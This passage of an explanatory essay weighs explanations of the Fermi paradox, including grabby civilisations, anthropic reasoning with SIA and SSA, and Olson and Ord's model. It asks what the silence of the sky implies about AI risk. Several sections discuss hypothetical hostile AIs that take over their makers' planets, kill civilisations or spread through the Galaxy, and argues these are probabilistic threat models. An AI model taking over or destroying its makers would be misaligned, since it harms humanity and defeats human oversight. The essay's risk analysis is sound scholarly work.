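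Berezin (2018) proposes a starker version in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*. The first life to travel between the stars destroys all its competitors, probably without noticing, as builders destroy an anthill. That life could be a biological species or a single rogue AI that turns every solar system into a computer. Berezin infers from our survival that nobody has done this yet in our region, so we are the first and may do it to everyone else.

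Berezin claims to need no controversial assumptions, but he makes the strong assumption that the first civilisation to expand always leaves no survivors. If it spared inhabited planets, species that evolved there later would see it. His argument also fits any rate at which civilisations arise, so unlike the grabby model it gives no estimate of how far away the others are or when we will meet them.

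### What each explanation requires

| Explanation | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is rare | At least one step before humanity's stage almost never happens | Many civilisations, or evidence that every early step is easy |
| Grabby civilisations | They are rare, and they expand at more than half the speed of light | Many civilisations in our own galaxy, or a clear alternative reason why humans are early |
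| First in, last out | The first expander in a region leaves no one else there | An older expanding civilisation that left others alive |
| AI filter | Many civilisations build AI, and practically none of them or their AIs become visible | Proof that civilisations are rare, or one visible expansion |

The rarity of life can explain the silence only if the failure rate is also extremely close to 100%, but chemistry can produce such a rate without any common cause. Suppose life needed one particular chain of 20 units, each of four possible kinds. A random chain would be the right one about once in a trillion attempts, and every extra unit would make that four times less likely. An AI filter would have to produce a similar failure rate through the decisions of intelligent beings, who can see danger, learn from mistakes and try different plans.

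The silence therefore supports an AI filter less than it first seems to. Suppose we initially give a perfect AI filter a probability of 10%. If we were certain that the Galaxy would otherwise hold a hundred visible civilisations, the silence would make us almost sure that the filter exists. But on the ranges Sandberg and colleagues chose, there is a 52% chance that we are alone even without a filter. A perfect filter then makes the silence at most about twice as likely, which raises our 10% to no more than about 18%.

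Several observations could change this. Telescopes are beginning to study the atmospheres of rocky planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, few of these planets will show signs of it. If the hard step is oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, many may have atmospheres like the early Earth's, but hardly any will have much oxygen. Finding many oxygen-rich planets with life would favour Mills and colleagues and leave more for a late filter to explain, although complex cells or intelligence could still be rare. Finding life unrelated to ours, on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System, would show that life can start easily.

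Red dwarfs, which last about a trillion years, offer another test. Hard steps should favour their planets so strongly that our living beside a star like the Sun is surprising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that these planets will prove at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than the Earth. If so, the grabby model's deadline is much less necessary. If the planets are as suitable as the Earth, the puzzle that the model is meant to solve is real. Astronomers could also look for long circular arcs across the sky, which would be the borders of territories that look only slightly different from their surroundings.

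An AI filter that killed civilisations and their AIs would leave ruins. If astronomers found traces of many dead civilisations that had all stopped at roughly humanity's level, rarity would no longer explain the silence. Astronomers would still have to work out whether AI, war or disease had killed those civilisations.

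## Does the silence say anything about our own chances with AI?

Ruins of many civilisations that had all stopped at humanity's level would be a clear warning to us. Nobody has found any, so the only evidence from the sky about our own chances is its emptiness. People usually infer that if many civilisations have reached our stage and none has become visible afterwards, something stops nearly all of them. Bostrom sees no reason to think we would be luckier than the rest.

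The silence alone doesn't tell us our chances, because it could mean that civilisations like ours rarely arise or that they rarely go on to colonise their galaxies. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) separates these possibilities using notation from Verendel and Häggström. Let N be the number of planets where life can start, p the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to colonise its galaxy. Only q concerns our future. The expected number of colonising civilisations is Npq, and since N is huge and we see none, pq must be tiny. But if N is 10^22, a p of 10^-22 with a q of 1 fits the silence as well as a p of 10^-2 with a q of 10^-20.

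### Why Bostrom hopes that Mars is dead

Evidence that p is large would be bad news, because q would then have to be small. This is why Bostrom hopes that probes will find only "dead rocks and lifeless sands" on Mars. If life had started independently on two planets of one star, it must have started millions of times across the Galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. A fossil of something more complex would be worse, and a vertebrate worst of all, because it would show that more of the early steps were easy.

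Suppose we are sure there is one main filter, and we give a 60% probability to the origin of life, 30% to a later step before humanity's stage, and 10% to a step still ahead of us. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life as the filter and raise the probability that the filter is ahead of us from 10% to 25%. If steps after vertebrates account for only 5 of the 30 percentage points, finding a fossil of an independently evolved vertebrate would raise that probability to 67%.

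Finding microbes on Mars would worry us more than finding no life would reassure us, because life might have failed to start there even if it starts easily elsewhere. If life had a 50% chance of starting on Mars, finding none would lower the probability of a late filter only from 10% to about 6%.

The life would also have to be unrelated to ours. Rocks from Mars have landed on Earth as meteorites, and microbes might have travelled in them. In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had sampled a rock with spots and minerals that ancient microbes might have left, but chemistry without life might also have produced them. Even if microbes were proven to have left them, we still wouldn't know whether that life began separately from ours.

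Life on Earth does not show that life starts easily, because everyone who asks how easily it starts lives on a planet where intelligence arose. Bostrom points out that this observation selection effect holds whether intelligence arises on many planets or on one in a million billion, as long as the universe is large enough for it to arise a few times.

### Counting everyone in our position

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence, because we should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin and puts one person in a sealed room if it lands heads, or 10,000 people in identical rooms if it lands tails. If you wake up in such a room, under SIA you should think tails 10,000 times more likely than heads, because tails gives 10,000 times as many people your experience.

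Grace (2010) applied this rule to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday* and concluded that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us. Two hypotheses about a million planets show how the argument works.

| | E (early filter) | L (late filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1 | 10,000 |
| Civilisations that then expand | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a civilisation at our stage expands | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

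On both hypotheses, one planet in a million eventually produces a visible civilisation, so they fit the silence equally well. But 10,000 civilisations reach our position under L and only one does under E, so SIA favours L by 10,000 to 1. That is enough to make someone who began 99% sure of E 99% sure of L instead. If we start out thinking E and L equally likely, our estimate of our chance of expanding falls from about 50% to about 1 in 5,000.

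This reverses the previous section's conclusion that an empty galaxy is unsurprising given how little we know about the origin of life. Under SIA, we should reject hypotheses that make civilisations like ours extremely rare. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates that civilisations should then be roughly as common as they can be without making the silence too unlikely. In *Very Bad News*, Hanson, who had used self-indication in his own arguments, accepted Grace's result.

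### A rival rule

The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the people who actually exist in our reference class. The reference class is the group of people we count ourselves among. In the sealed room, SSA favours neither heads nor tails if the class contains only people in such rooms, because all of them have your experience however the coin lands.

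In the filter case, SSA's answer depends on whom we count. If we count only people at humanity's stage, everyone we count is in our position on both E and L, so SSA gives no reason to prefer L. Suppose we also count the descendants of the civilisation that expands, and they outnumber the people of one civilisation at our stage by a million to one. Then about one person in a million lives at our stage on E, compared with about one in a hundred on L, so SSA favours L by about 9,900 to 1, almost as strongly as SIA does.

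This second result resembles the older doomsday argument, which also uses SSA. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. We would be unusually early if trillions more followed, so SSA favours an early end for humanity. SIA cancels this argument, since a longer human future brings more people into existence. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why SIA doesn't also cancel the filter version. The two cases differ because a longer human future adds no people at our stage, whereas a later filter adds whole civilisations at that stage.

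In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace compared SIA and SSA with a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, under which we weight each hypothesis by the chance that anyone has exactly our experiences. It usually gives similar answers to SIA, because a larger population at our stage makes an exact match more likely. Grace's summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, argues that we therefore don't need to settle which rule is right before we worry more about the future. This argument doesn't always hold for SSA, as the narrow reference class shows, and her thesis also says that SSA gives different results with some parameters.

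### Why people dispute SIA

The best-known objection to SIA is called the presumptuous philosopher. In this thought experiment, two physical theories fit all the evidence, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers. Under SIA, a philosopher could tell physicists that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true and that they don't need an experiment to decide. One reader of Grace's summary joked that SIA also proves that each solar system has had a long sequence of civilisations, which would be evidence for dinosaurs on the Moon.

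*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with some even stranger conclusions. People who favour a narrow reference class would dispute this, but if the paper is right, nobody can escape the pessimism just by giving up SIA.

Others accept SIA but deny that it supports Grace's conclusion. *SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time. We know roughly how old the Galaxy is, so the relevant number is how many civilisations each hypothesis predicts at our stage at about our date. That number may differ from the total that reach our stage over all time.

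Another objection, which *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* makes at length, is that we might be in a simulation. Suppose that, on either hypothesis, the one civilisation that expands runs computer simulations of a billion young civilisations whose members have experiences like ours. Then E contains a billion and one civilisations in our apparent position and L contains a billion and ten thousand, so SIA barely favours L. In a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, someone who had modelled such simulations reports that SIA then does not imply doom. On this assumption, however, we are almost certainly in a simulation ourselves.

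### How much the absence of expanders should change

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, calculate the size of the shift for civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy. They account for when we live by counting only civilisations that appear 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in unoccupied space.

Let γ be the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear, q the chance that one of them goes on to expand, and v the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. The number of civilisations in our position is then proportional to

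γ × exp(−γqv³s)

The first factor is how often such civilisations arise, and the second is the share of space that is still empty. The constant s depends on the history of the universe and of planet formation. Nobody knows γ, so Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude over a very wide range as equally likely, which means weighting each value by 1/γ. This cancels the γ in front, and adding up what remains over all values of γ gives very nearly

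1/(qv³s)

Under SIA, we should therefore divide our original probability for each value of q by q, and for each speed v by v³, then rescale each set of probabilities to sum to 1. If we first thought that q was equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, the lower value becomes a hundred times as likely as the higher one. The shift is stronger for speed. Someone who first thought that the maximum speed was equally likely to be 10% or 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the slower one.

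Surprisingly, a survey of the sky then makes no further difference to q, whether it finds no expanding civilisations, one or many. A perfect search that found none would reverse the whole shift in v. An empty sky would be evidence that expanding civilisations are rare, but a low γ explains that as easily as a low q.

Almost all the pessimism in Olson and Ord's result comes from SIA rather than the silence. They suggest that γ could be anywhere from 10^-100 to 10^10 civilisations per billion years in a cube of space a billion light years on each side. If we use that range in the same model without SIA, and weight each value of q only by the chance that a civilisation at our stage sees an empty sky, the silence favours a q of 0.5% over one of 50% by only about 1.02 to 1. The ratio is so close to 1 because the sky would be empty anyway for nearly all values of γ.

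If SIA is right, the pessimism extends to every danger that all civilisations at our stage must face. Olson and Ord split q into separate chances, such as the chance of surviving until expansion is possible and the chance of then choosing to expand. Each of these shifts downwards by the same rule, so we can't attribute all of the change to peaceful civilisations that stay at home. The shift disappears once humanity begins to expand, because we are more likely to succeed at that if q is high.

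They also propose a test. Since SIA predicts a surprisingly low speed limit, fast spacecraft should run into unforeseen difficulties. If very high speeds came to look practical, that would discredit the prediction about speed, and with it the prediction about human survival. Finding that fast spacecraft are impractical would be weaker evidence in the other direction, because the reasons might have nothing to do with SIA.

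### A late filter is probably not hostile AI

A filter that lies ahead of us need not be AI, even though AI is the most discussed future danger. Naudé connects the two, suggesting that every civilisation may discover superintelligence and die of it, and he takes a possible late filter as a reason to take AI risk seriously. But he also argues that superintelligent AIs would have strong reasons to colonise the Galaxy, and if they do, they can't explain why it is empty.

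In the example with a million planets, only one civilisation in 10,000 leaves anything visible on hypothesis L. If a hostile AI would always spread, for the reasons Hanson and Lewis gave, at most one of the 10,000 can have ended that way. The other 9,999 must have died or stagnated quietly. Hostile AI of this kind is a serious danger mainly on hypothesis E, where something will spread from our civilisation and might be an AI that has killed us.

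Suppose that anything that spreads from a planet has a 10% chance of being a hostile AI. If we consider E and L equally likely, our risk of ending this way is about 5%. Applying SIA lowers that risk to about 0.002% and raises the risk that we never expand from about 50% to 99.98%. SIA therefore nearly rules out the AI catastrophe that people discuss most, in which a hostile AI takes over and spreads from Earth. A reader of Grace's summary wrote, more modestly, that AI becomes less of a concern relative to other risks than we would otherwise have estimated.

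Finding microbes on Mars, which Bostrom would consider a bad omen, would have a similar but smaller effect. In the earlier example, the discovery raised the probability of a late filter from 10% to 25%. If hostile AI has a 10% chance of killing us when the filter is early and practically none when it is late, the overall chance that it kills us would fall from 9% to 7.5%.

AI could still cause a silent failure by helping to destroy its makers before it can survive without them. Evidence for a late filter raises the probability of this and other silent failures, so it should shift our worry from an AI that takes over and spreads to one that helps us destroy ourselves.

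In *When two existential risks are better than one*, James Miller (2018) describes the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as "anti-correlated" and builds models in which at most one of them threatens us. He finds that we should possibly be more optimistic about our long-term survival if we have convincing evidence for both dangers than if we have it for only one.

This can happen if we aren't sure how far to trust our evidence. Suppose the filter and hostile AI each have a 10% chance of being our real danger, and there is an 80% chance that neither is. Suppose also that our methods have a 50% chance of being perfect, so that they warn only of the real danger. Otherwise they are useless, and warn of each danger independently half the time. One warning, about AI for instance, raises the total risk from 20% to 43%. Two warnings can't both be right, so if we got both, we would know that our methods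 are useless, and the risk would go back to 20%.

The result depends on that doubt. If we trust each warning enough to make its danger ten times more likely relative to the alternatives, the same starting figures give a risk of about 58% after one warning and 71% after two. Miller's "possibly" therefore matters, as does the premise that the two dangers can't both occur, which is false if an AI can destroy its makers and leave no trace.

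### Does the silence show that AI is safe?

Some people infer from the silence that we have little to fear from AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that, unless humanity is unique, something must limit civilisations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude. That limit might be self-destruction, but it can't be indifferent AIs that endlessly consume resources, since we would see them. The essay finds many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter but none to worry about conventional AI risk. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* reports that people who discussed its risk model similarly argued that the Fermi paradox points to self-destruction and fits poorly with an AI takeover.

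We can infer something about our own risk from the silence only if other civilisations have built advanced AI. If a hundred had done so where we could see the results, and each had a 10% chance of producing a hostile AI that spread, the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 100,000. The silence would then be strong evidence that the true risk was much lower than 10%. But if nobody else has built advanced AI, we would see no hostile AIs however high the risk.

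We can combine the two cases by using the 52% chance that Sandberg and colleagues gave, before considering any observations, that we are alone in the Galaxy. Suppose that otherwise there have been a hundred such civilisations, and that we start with even odds between a 10% risk and no risk. Suppose too, for the moment, that civilisations that survive AI never spread. The silence then lowers the probability of the 10% risk from 50% to about 34%, which is only slightly reassuring.

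Even this depends on survivors staying at home. If AI is safe, it should also be very useful for space travel, and we don't see civilisations that have spread with its help either. Suppose that half of all survivors would spread. The chance that a hundred civilisations would all stay invisible is then 0.5^100 if AI poses no risk, and 0.45^100 if it poses a 10% risk. Both are so small that the silence almost certainly means that we are alone, and the odds between a safe AI and a dangerous one remain even. We could infer from the silence that AI is safe only if we knew that many civilisations had built it and that the survivors rarely left home.
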